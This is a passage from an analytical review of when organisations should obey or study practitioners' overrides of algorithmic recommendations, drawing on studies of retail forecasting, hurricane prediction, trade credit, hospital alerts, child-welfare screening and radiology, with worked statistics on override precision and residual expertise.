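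The review counts against the argument that practitioners' private information justifies overrides. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand. Using a statistical procedure to remove bias from the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate, so some of the planners' errors were regular enough for a formula to correct.

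Counting products measures value incompletely because it treats cheap and expensive items alike. The merchants in the second car-parts experiment would have looked mediocre on such a count, yet they raised profit. But the review covers far more forecasts than either experiment, and it gives no reason to expect that planners will usually do as well as those merchants. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, an older survey of 149 forecasters, concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they limited adjustments and asked for written reasons.

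Habit can also account for overrides that look like expertise. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the clothing retailer Zara, which gave its country managers software that recommended prices for clearance sales. The software had raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it after the full launch in 2010. Before they had the software, they set prices by how quickly stock would run out, and many went on doing so. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that stock would take to sell raised the probability of an override by 2.3%, and each extra price a manager had to set raised it by 6.8%.

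Zara let its managers keep overriding the software but changed what they saw on the screen. Displaying the revenue measure that the software was maximising had no significant effect on how often managers followed its recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, acceptance among franchise managers rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the changes also helped raise revenue. A company can therefore leave the final say with its managers and still reduce the overrides that come from focusing on the wrong measure.

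### Hurricane forecasters and a better model

The practitioner's advantage may shrink as models improve. Hurricane forecasting is an unusually good test of this, because forecasters publish their predictions and it is soon clear who was right. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours. Its forecasters consult many models, and in 2025 they used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind.

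On average, forecasters would have predicted storms' paths more accurately by copying DeepMind's model. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared official forecasts for the 2025 season with the guidance available in time to prepare them. In the Atlantic, the forecasters predicted paths better than most models, but DeepMind's was slightly more accurate than they were from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the gap had grown to as much as 30% for five-day forecasts.

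Blending a strong model with weaker ones can make a forecast worse. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that, in one case, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there in October 2026. A forecaster who gave all the models equal weight would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

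Forecasters did better at predicting a storm's strength. In the Atlantic in 2025 they beat every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and roughly matched DeepMind's at other times. They were particularly good at rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) within a day. Cangialosi and colleagues scored these predictions as

hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

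Forecasters could not raise this score just by predicting rapid intensification more often, because false alarms count against them. Over the 2023–2025 seasons, they detected more cases than the models and scored higher. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model entered use, so the result does not show that forecasters still do better than that model. In a striking recent case, NOAA, the agency that runs the hurricane center, reports that its forecasters predicted five days before Hurricane Melissa's landfall in 2025 that the storm, which was still a tropical storm, would strengthen rapidly to category 4.

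Forecasters also aim for consistency, a goal the model does not have. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth with each new run, while officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need a steady forecast. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. During Hurricane Lowell in 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest errors, but its predictions at first shifted far more than the official forecast. Some of the forecasters' shortfall in accuracy is therefore deliberate. It is less clear that consistency requires a person, since a formula that averaged successive runs would also produce a steadier forecast.

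### People, language models and stock orders

Older stock-control formulas did not account for promotions or swimwear seasons, and supplying that knowledge was a large part of the planner's job. Language models can now do some of this work. Baek and colleagues tested this on 1,320 simulated stock problems, using both real and artificial demand. A standard formula alone scored 0.445 on normalised profit. When the language model Gemini 3 Flash was given the formula's recommendation and allowed to override it, the score rose to 0.538. The model detected shifts in demand and orders that had gone missing, although, like human planners, it sometimes treated random variation as a real change.

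The researchers then asked 69 people in a classroom to play an inventory game on three problems taken from real data. Players who had the final say over the formula's orders scored 0.466, compared with 0.376 for the formula alone. Players who had the final say over orders from the formula and language model together scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for that system alone. The differences were statistically significant in preregistered tests.

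In a third arrangement, the AI placed the orders, and players could only give it general guidance every four periods. With this intermittent supervision, the score was 0.464, well below the 0.534 that players achieved when they decided each order themselves.

Private information probably explains little of this gain, because the game gave people and software much the same facts. Players helped most when the language model reasoned badly, for example when it failed to infer that an order would never arrive. Baek and colleagues also estimated that on each problem at least 30% to 60% of people did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. But a classroom game is very different from a real warehouse, and a stronger model may track orders more reliably.

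Software is also taking over the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that use outside information to revise a statistical forecast and attach evidence to each change. These agents can use a promotion calendar or a news report, but not what a supplier said over lunch unless somebody writes it down. The case for human overrides therefore increasingly rests on unrecorded facts.

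### Lenders with a slider

A field experiment in trade credit, where suppliers deliver goods to a business and let it pay later, found a boundary of this kind. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that pools payment records from many suppliers. Its neural network predicts whether a borrower will pay late, which the system turns into a score and a recommended credit limit. Suppliers' own rules often restricted how far their staff could depart from that limit.

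The study covered 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider, initially set to the recommended limit, with instructions to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other lenders still saw only the recommended limit. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's limits but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Most earlier research on discretion looked at how lenders avoid bad borrowers. These lenders seem to have used their discretion largely to find good customers whom the model had underrated.

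Over the next two months, the share of credit that fell overdue declined by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the others. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. The researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups of lenders for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that models may now include much of what an outsider can learn about a visible company, which leaves lenders an advantage only with the most obscure borrowers.

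Lenders' notes give some idea of what they knew. Lenders were more likely to comment on the borrowers for whom they departed furthest from the model. One customer had assured its supplier that "we will eventually pay you guys", because the supplier had offered generous terms from the beginning. Payment records don't include promises like that, and a lender who knows the customer can judge whether to believe one.

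Two months is a short time to judge credit, and the researchers did not register the experiment's subgroups in advance. A machine-learning search for the borrowers whose limits changed most found a similar group, but that shows where lenders used their discretion, not whether it improved results. Lenders without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not show how the model would have done without people.

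But lenders with the slider did worse than the control group where several suppliers competed for the same borrower. More of their credit fell overdue, and their borrowers' credit scores declined by 1.2 points more on a scale of 0 to 100. These overrides were mistakes when judged by the model's objective of avoiding late payment.

But suppliers lend to sell goods, and orders grew by 68% more among lenders with the slider. Costello and colleagues infer that lenders accepted riskier customers in exchange for sales, a goal that the model did not include. The evidence for this is indirect, because the order data cover each lender's whole business and partly reflect customers' own projections. They cannot show that the contested borrowers placed the extra orders. The researchers also did not measure profit, so it is unclear whether the sales were worth the risk. A supplier that judged its staff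 only by late payments would count every such loan as an error, even if it was profitable.

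## The case for treating overrides as fault reports

An organisation can study an override without obeying it. The car-parts retailer could have ignored its buyers' vetoes on older products, where the vetoes lost money, and still checked them for signs that its demand forecasts were failing. Supporters of the third position want organisations to study overrides routinely, even where practitioners are wrong so often that the recommendation should stand.

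Developers who treat overrides as fault reports can tolerate many false ones because a correct report may be worth far more as evidence of a flaw in the model than as a decision. If a doctor notices that the Glasgow-Blatchford score ignores blood thinners, following the doctor's advice changes one patient's treatment, but adding blood thinners to the score changes treatment for every patient who takes them.

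### Two thresholds

Suppose a model errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. Staff override 80 of its recommendations, of which 24 were wrong.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 844 | 56 | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

If the organisation obeys these overrides, it removes 24 errors and adds 56, so the total rises from 100 to 132. Banning overrides would prevent that increase, but it would also remove a useful way to find the model's errors. The model was wrong in 30% of the overridden cases and only 8.3% of the accepted ones. Someone who reviews the 80 overridden cases will find 24 errors, while 80 cases picked at random would contain about 8.

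At 30%, override precision is below the 50% needed to justify obeying overrides when both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

The threshold for reviewing depends on the alternative, which is to check cases at random. Let *V* be the average value of finding an error, *r* the cost of checking a case, *p* override precision and *e* the model's error rate. Checking a random case then brings a net gain of *e* × *V* − *r* on average, and checking an overridden case brings *p* × *V* − *r*. Overrides also cost something to collect, because practitioners must record them and somebody must gather the records. If this adds *k* per case, overrides are the better cases to review when

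(*p* − *e*) × *V* > *k*, or *p* > *e* + *k* ÷ *V*

If finding an error is worth $100 and recording an override costs $5, precision must be above 15% in this example. The review must also pay for itself, which at 30% precision means that checking a case must cost less than $25.

*V* varies greatly between systems. A reviewer who traces an error to bad luck has nothing to repair, and distinguishing such errors from those caused by a misspecified model is itself a statistical problem. Reviews are most useful where faults repeat and someone can fix them, as with a badly written rule in hospital software.

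The earlier identity *p* × *o* = *c* × *e*, where *o* is the override rate and *c* is error capture, gives another way to state the advantage over random checks:

*p* ÷ *e* = *c* ÷ *o*

Here staff overrode 24% of the model's errors but only 8% of all its recommendations, so errors were three times as common among the overrides as in the whole set. This ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *o*, where *o* is the share of all recommendations that staff override, because they cannot override more than 100% of the errors. As people override more, this limit falls, which restricts how well overrides can point to errors.

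Even a good set of overrides can miss most of the model's errors. In the example, 76 of the 100 errors are in accepted cases, so an organisation that reviewed only overrides would badly underestimate the model's error rate.

### Angry comments and broken alerts

Hospital alerts provide a direct test, because a reviewer can check the patient's chart and the rule's logic to see whether an alert should have appeared. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reading doctors' and nurses' reasons for dismissing alerts noticed that some were angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated whether these angry comments could help a hospital find its faulty rules.

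Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert. The study examined the 120 rules that had drawn at least 10 written comments, 36,369 comments in all. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. A rule that worked as written but left out an important fact in the chart counted as one that could be improved. A second reviewer then assessed each verdict.

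Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 had no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all 282 active rules.

In some comments, staff nearly identified the fault themselves. One alert warned that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Staff replied that the patient had been tested and the result was normal. The rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, the number of alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

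Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol. The drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule did not include. Comments on this alert ranged from "He is on beta blocker!" to "you are stupid". A third rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

The 26.6% figure may include rules that nearly always worked, because a single misfire was enough to make a rule "broken". But the true share of faulty rules may be higher, because nobody checked the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments. Without those checks, the study cannot compare *p* with *e*. If none of the unchecked rules was faulty, faults were more than twice as common among the checked rules as among all rules. If the unchecked rules were faulty as often as the checked ones, the number of comments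 did not help in choosing which rules to inspect, although the comments still helped the team find out what was wrong.

#### Did more comments mean more faults?

Few hospitals can investigate every rule by hand, so Aaron and colleagues tried three automatic ways to put the worst rules first. The simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting frustration. The third used a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to identify comments that deserved investigation.

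The table shows how many faulty rules each method put near the top of its ranking. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one. A random order gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

| Ranking | Faulty in top 10 | Faulty in top 20 | Faulty in top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | about 6 | 12 or 13 | about 19 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
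| Share of comments with frustrated wording | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by the classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

Aaron and colleagues describe the first ranking as worse than random. Over the whole list, its AUC of 0.487 is practically the same as chance. But its top 20 rules included only 8 faulty ones, and a random order would put 8 or fewer there only about 2% of the time. If that shortfall is real, frequent comments are a mild sign that a rule is sound, and a hospital that began with the most-commented rules would waste effort.

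An alert with many legitimate exceptions could collect many comments without being broken, because people often use the comment box for something other than complaints. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, sorted 200 comments from two American hospital groups, half of them override comments and half from a separate feedback form. In 22% of the comments, staff explained why the patient was an exception, and in another 10% they accepted the alert or supplied the information it required. In only 19% did they say that the alert had appeared when it should not have. In another 12% they cited something the software could not read, such as a colleague's spoken permission.

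The two better rankings used what people wrote in their comments. Their scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the reviewer who labelled comments for the classifier also judged the rules, partly by following up on comments. As Aaron and colleagues acknowledge, the rankings predict which rules a reviewer was likely to investigate, and only indirectly which were faulty. The classifier took much more work than the word list and found only one more faulty rule in the top 20. The hospital adopted neither as a filter. Comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read every comment each day, with the angry ones highlighted.

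#### What one comment can be worth

At one of the hospital groups that Rubins and colleagues studied, an alert warned anaesthetists that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker. A staff member dismissed it with the comment that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team found that carvedilol, a beta blocker, was missing from the rule's list. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

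The two groups collected 623,270 override comments in about three and a half years. The team at Mass General Brigham, one of the groups, spent about an hour each working day reading them, plus up to 30 minutes checking patients' records more closely. Some of the comments were useless or worse. A few users typed their passwords into the box, and others left instructions for colleagues who would never see them.

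Language models can reduce the number of override comments that people have to read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, a model now several generations old, 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked it to summarise why staff had dismissed the alerts. Two doctors summarised the same comments. Five experts, who did not know which summaries came from the model, rated GPT-4's as more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about as clear, accurate and useful. The test was small, with only eight alerts and five raters. The summaries also cover only what staff believed was wrong, so somebody still has to check the rule behind each alert.

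### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

Doctors who wrote angry comments knew they were reporting a fault. Practitioners can also mark a model's errors without realising that anything is broken, as happened during the glitch in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county later recalculated the scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues knew both the score hotline workers saw for each family and the score they should have seen.

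Workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. If they had followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not that score was correct. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others.

These decisions also looked sensible afterwards. Social workers visited the families that hotline staff had screened in and decided whether to offer them services. Within the same range of scores, they offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

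Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The tool flagged families with a high predicted risk of a child's removal, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen them out. Workers screened out 34% of all flagged families and 43% of those flagged only because of the glitch. By the formula above, mistaken flags were 43 ÷ 34, or about 1.3, times as common among overridden flags as among all flags, so checking overrides was only slightly better than checking flags at random.

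De-Arteaga and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022, adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the time of year and the individual worker. Workers again avoided missing families whose risk the tool had underestimated. They tended to accept the tool's recommendations slightly too readily when screening a family out needed approval, although the estimate is imprecise. The approval rule may have discouraged some overrides that would have exposed mistaken flags.

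Workers may not have recognised wrong scores as wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. The Allegheny workers may have ignored a middling score and decided from the call and the family's records. This makes little difference for finding faults, because a list of families whom workers investigated despite a modest score would still have contained an unusually large share of miscalculated scores.

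It mattered that the workers could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and that they had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. Access to the correct history also made the glitch unusually easy to expose. If the records had been wrong too, workers would have had much less reason to depart from the score.

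### Planted errors in an AI judge

In Allegheny, nobody controlled which scores were wrong or by how much, but Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) deliberately introduced errors in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI system that watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

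The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. After discarding unclear cases, they had 26 planted errors to analyse.

Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overrides may therefore reveal a model's occasional large errors sooner than another model's constant small ones, even if the small errors do more harm in total.

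At these rates, objections can meet one of the two thresholds but not the other. Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 scores, 100 of them wrong, and experts detect errors as they did in this study. They would object to 44 wrong scores and 90 right ones, a precision of 33%. Replacing every disputed score would do more harm than good, but a reviewer would find errors three times as often among the disputed scores as among all the scores. Objections would be right more than half the time only if the judge were wrong in more than about 19% of cases.

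Experts revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so a revision was very weak evidence of an AI error. Many had noticed a problem but left their own score unchanged. A log of only changed decisions would have missed most of what the agreement ratings revealed, which is a reason to ask practitioners what they think of a recommendation as well as what they decided.

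The study was small, and one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the reference scores. However, detection hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own first scores as the standard. More seriously, they kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video. Experts may do much worse when spotting an error requires specialist knowledge. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts, scoring on their own, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI noticed the mistake. If the AI had made the same mistake, these experts would probably not have objected.

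### When staff dismiss almost everything

Experts in a study of 12 videos can think about each score, but a hospital doctor may see dozens of alerts in a shift and dismiss most of them by reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss important warnings. If most dismissals are routine, critics can reasonably ask what anyone would learn by studying them.

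*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that may be dangerous together. On average, staff overrode 79.8% of the warnings. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

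Much of this variation comes from the kind of alert, as in the intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, but the way the software presents an alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where about 97% of mandatory alerts led to a prescription being intercepted, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The 99% of reminders that changed nothing are poor evidence about the prescriptions, because the hospital had made reminders easy to ignore.

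However, a high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped thinking. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, in a system that had already removed many unimportant warnings. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. If wrongly dismissing a warning does three times as much harm as wrongly heeding one, overrides must be right more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm, and these would fall short even though most were right.

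#### How fatigue weakens the signal

Routine dismissals make overrides weaker evidence of model errors. Suppose the staff in the 1,000-case example also dismiss 200 of the other 920 recommendations without looking at them. About 17 of the 200 will be wrong by chance. The 280 overrides now contain about 41 errors, so precision falls from 30% to about 14%. A reviewer must check about seven overrides to find one error, instead of three or four. This is still better than checking ten random cases per error, but it may no longer justify the effort of collecting the overrides.

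When staff override 80% of alerts, a common rate for medication alerts, the limit of 1 ÷ *o* means that mistaken alerts can be at most 1.25 times as common among overridden alerts as among all alerts, even if staff never accept a mistaken one. Reviewing these overrides one at a time is therefore hardly better than reviewing alerts at random. If staff habitually dismiss an alert that is usually right, their overrides may even contain a smaller share of mistaken alerts than a random sample.

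The objection therefore holds against treating every dismissal as a report about that particular alert, but it is much weaker against reading written reasons, which take some effort to give. At the two hospital groups that Rubins and colleagues studied, staff commented on fewer than 2% of alerts, and those few comments led the team to real faults. Clicks on a frowning face with no explanation didn't help, because nobody could tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole computer system. But faults go unreported when tired staff write nothing, as often happened in the Saudi study.

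Organisations can also study all the overrides of a given rule together instead of case by case. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff dismissed one of these alerts almost 300,000 times in six months. It was an instruction to doctors to verify which medicines a new patient took at home, and it appeared if they opened the list before a pharmacist had finished with it.

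A panel of experts discussed the eight of these alerts whose override rates had been steady. They attributed three to poor design and one to overlapping work between doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The other four existed mainly to meet regulations, so the hospital could not simply remove them. The panel traced none of the eight to the kind of broken logic the Boston team had found. Hospitals can use large override totals to find the alerts that waste the most time, but written complaints are better for finding rules that do the wrong thing.

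Neither method can detect a missing alert, because staff then have nothing to override. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults in hospital software were widespread and often lasted a long time, and that missing alerts were particularly hard to detect. The Boston hospital group therefore also monitors how often each rule produces an alert, since a sudden drop may mean the rule has stopped working.

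## Whether practitioners know something the model does not

Much of the case for obeying or studying overrides depends on practitioners having information the model lacks. An organisation might check this by comparing the accuracy of their predictions with the model's. If practitioners do better, they must be using something the model misses. If they do worse, they may still have useful information but handle the rest of the evidence badly, so the comparison cannot rule that information out.

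### How a worse forecaster can know more

Alur and colleagues give an example in which an outcome *Y* is the sum of two facts and some noise:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + *ε*

An algorithm sees only *X*, while a human expert sees both *X* and *U*. *X* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, *U* anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm's best forecast is *X* itself. The expert is cruder and notices only whether each fact is positive (counted as 1) or negative (counted as −1):

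expert's forecast = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + the expert's own noise

The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from not seeing *U*. The expert's is 2.67, and even the best rescaling of the expert's forecasts reduces it only to 1.92.

A different expert, who ignored *U* and forecast sign(*X*) plus the same amount of noise, would also have an error of 2.67, but only the expert who uses *U* can improve the algorithm. Anyone who knows *X* can subtract sign(*X*) from that expert's forecast, which leaves sign(*U*) plus noise. Adding a quarter of this remainder to the algorithm's forecast lowers its error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

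That improvement comes from residual expertise, the predictive information in a person's judgment that remains after everything the model knows is taken into account.

### Testing for expertise by swapping decisions

In practice nobody recording the data sees *U*, so researchers have to detect its influence indirectly. Alur and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that the person has no residual expertise. Formally, the outcome *Y* and the person's judgment *Ŷ* are independent given the model's inputs *X*:

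*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

If doctors deciding whom to admit know nothing relevant beyond the model's inputs, then among patients with identical inputs, those they admit should be no more likely to have a bad outcome than those they send home. Testing this prediction takes four steps.

1. Pair up cases that have identical inputs, or inputs as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the mistakes in the decisions that people actually made.
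3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the whole exercise many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of these shuffled data sets that contain no more mistakes than the real one, splitting ties at random.

The share from the last step is in effect the p-value, the probability that people with no extra information would have done at least this well by luck. If two patients look the same to the model and the doctor knows nothing else useful, which one the doctor admitted is a matter of chance, and swapping the decisions should not add mistakes on average. If swapping usually does add mistakes, the doctor must have been telling the patients apart.

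With yes-or-no decisions, a matched pair affects the result only if its two decisions differ and its two outcomes differ. Suppose a doctor admits one of two matched patients and sends the other home, and the admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment for a haemorrhage while the other recovers. Swapping the decisions would produce one missed haemorrhage and one needless admission. If the doctor had admitted the wrong patient, swapping would remove one mistake of each kind. Because the two kinds of mistake always appear or disappear together, the result is the same however much worse a missed haemorrhage is than a needless admission.

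Alur and colleagues tried the test on simulated data from the *X* + *U* example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs. It detected the expert's use of *U* 94% of the time. When they matched cases on both *X* and *U*, so that nothing remained hidden, it gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

The test is less reliable when the pairs are poorly matched, because two people with different inputs may get different decisions based on information the model already has. In a simulation with no private information, Alur and colleagues forced all 500 cases into pairs, and the test wrongly reported expertise every time. With small samples, the test can miss real expertise. With 200 cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting an expert only if that expert could correctly tell the two members of a matched pair apart about 75% of the time. With 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough. A negative result from a small hospital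 is therefore weak evidence that its doctors know nothing the model does not.

### What emergency doctors knew about bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to their 3,617 bleeding patients, who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, and compared the doctors' decisions with simple cutoffs on the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with bad outcomes who were admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients who were sent home.

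| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Scores above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Scores above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Doctors were less accurate than the score at most cutoffs, because they admitted about twice as many patients as had a bad outcome. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy column might conclude it could leave these decisions to the score.

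The swapping test gave a different result. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs to the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair left the number of mistakes unchanged in 956 pairs, increased it in 42 and reduced it in 2. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping would have been equally likely to increase or reduce mistakes in each of those 44 pairs. A split this uneven would then occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries.

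The result held when they matched patients in other ways. Among pairs with the same total score, swapping made 36 worse and 3 better. The score sorts measurements such as blood pressure into broad bands, so they also matched patients on the exact measurements. No two patients were identical on these, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, swapping made 36 worse and 6 better.

These counts show that the doctors had useful information, but not how often they used it. Pairs with different decisions were bound to be scarce because the doctors admitted almost everyone. The test also pools all the doctors and all their decisions, including the many that agreed with the score, so some doctors may have had no residual expertise.

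#### Nine inputs are not the whole record

No formula that uses only the nine inputs could reproduce what these doctors knew. A model that also used the rest of the medical record might, since some records list blood thinners. A positive test result can therefore be a reason to improve the model as well as to keep consulting doctors.

#### Admission can affect the outcome

A more troubling limit is that doctors' decisions may have influenced the outcomes used to judge them. The study counted an urgent procedure to stop bleeding as a bad outcome, and patients can have one only in hospital. If a doctor admitted one of two patients with identical bleeds and sent the other home, the first might have the procedure while the second recovered without it. The doctor would then look perceptive in the records, even if the choice had been random.

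Two features of the study reduce this problem. Specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure, and patients who went home and came back within 30 days still bleeding counted as bad outcomes. But the researchers could see only returns to the same hospital group. Admission could also have biased the result the other way, because good care that prevented deaths would make admitted patients look as if they had never needed a bed. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change outcomes. Their evidence for residual expertise is strong if such effects were small.

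### Which cases benefit from human judgment

A hospital that accepts the result will want to know which patients its doctors can tell apart. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the same data and found that even nine simple inputs divided 2,893 of the patients into 669 combinations. Most combinations contained only a handful of patients, too few to judge a doctor on.

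Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, solve this by using larger groups. They call a group of cases indistinguishable to a set of models if none of the models can predict who within the group will have the outcome. More precisely, for every model *f* in the set,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α*

within the group, where *α* is a small number. The models may still be useful for deciding which group a patient belongs to. Once the patient is in the group, though, they have almost nothing left to contribute, so any link between a person's judgment and the outcome is information that none of them provides.

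The size of that link also determines how much the person can help. Suppose an analyst fits a straight-line formula that predicts *Y* from the person's judgment *Ŷ*, using only the cases in one group. If *Ŷ* lies between 0 and 1, the formula's average squared error will be lower than any model's by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*

Fitting such a line reduces the error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of *Ŷ*. The 4 appears because a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above one quarter. If the person's judgment is unrelated to the outcome within a group, the formula gives it no weight in that group.

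#### Radiologists and eight algorithms

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Over all 500 X-rays, these three radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well.

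All eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in 148 of the patients (29.6%). The three radiologists disagreed with some of these diagnoses, and Alur and colleagues report that each radiologist did better than every algorithm on this group. The researchers measured performance by the correlation between diagnoses and correct answers, which is zero for any algorithm that gives every patient the same diagnosis.

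Counting correct decisions gives a less impressive result. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. In the table, the radiologists' readings count as overrides of the algorithms, although the radiologists had seen only the X-rays.

| | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected | Override precision | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
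| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | – | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% | 107 |

If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, following the first or third radiologist would have produced one more correct decision, and following the second would have produced nine fewer. The same readings were much more useful as evidence about the algorithms, which were wrong for 28% of the patients in this group but for 41% to 53% of those whose diagnosis a radiologist rejected.

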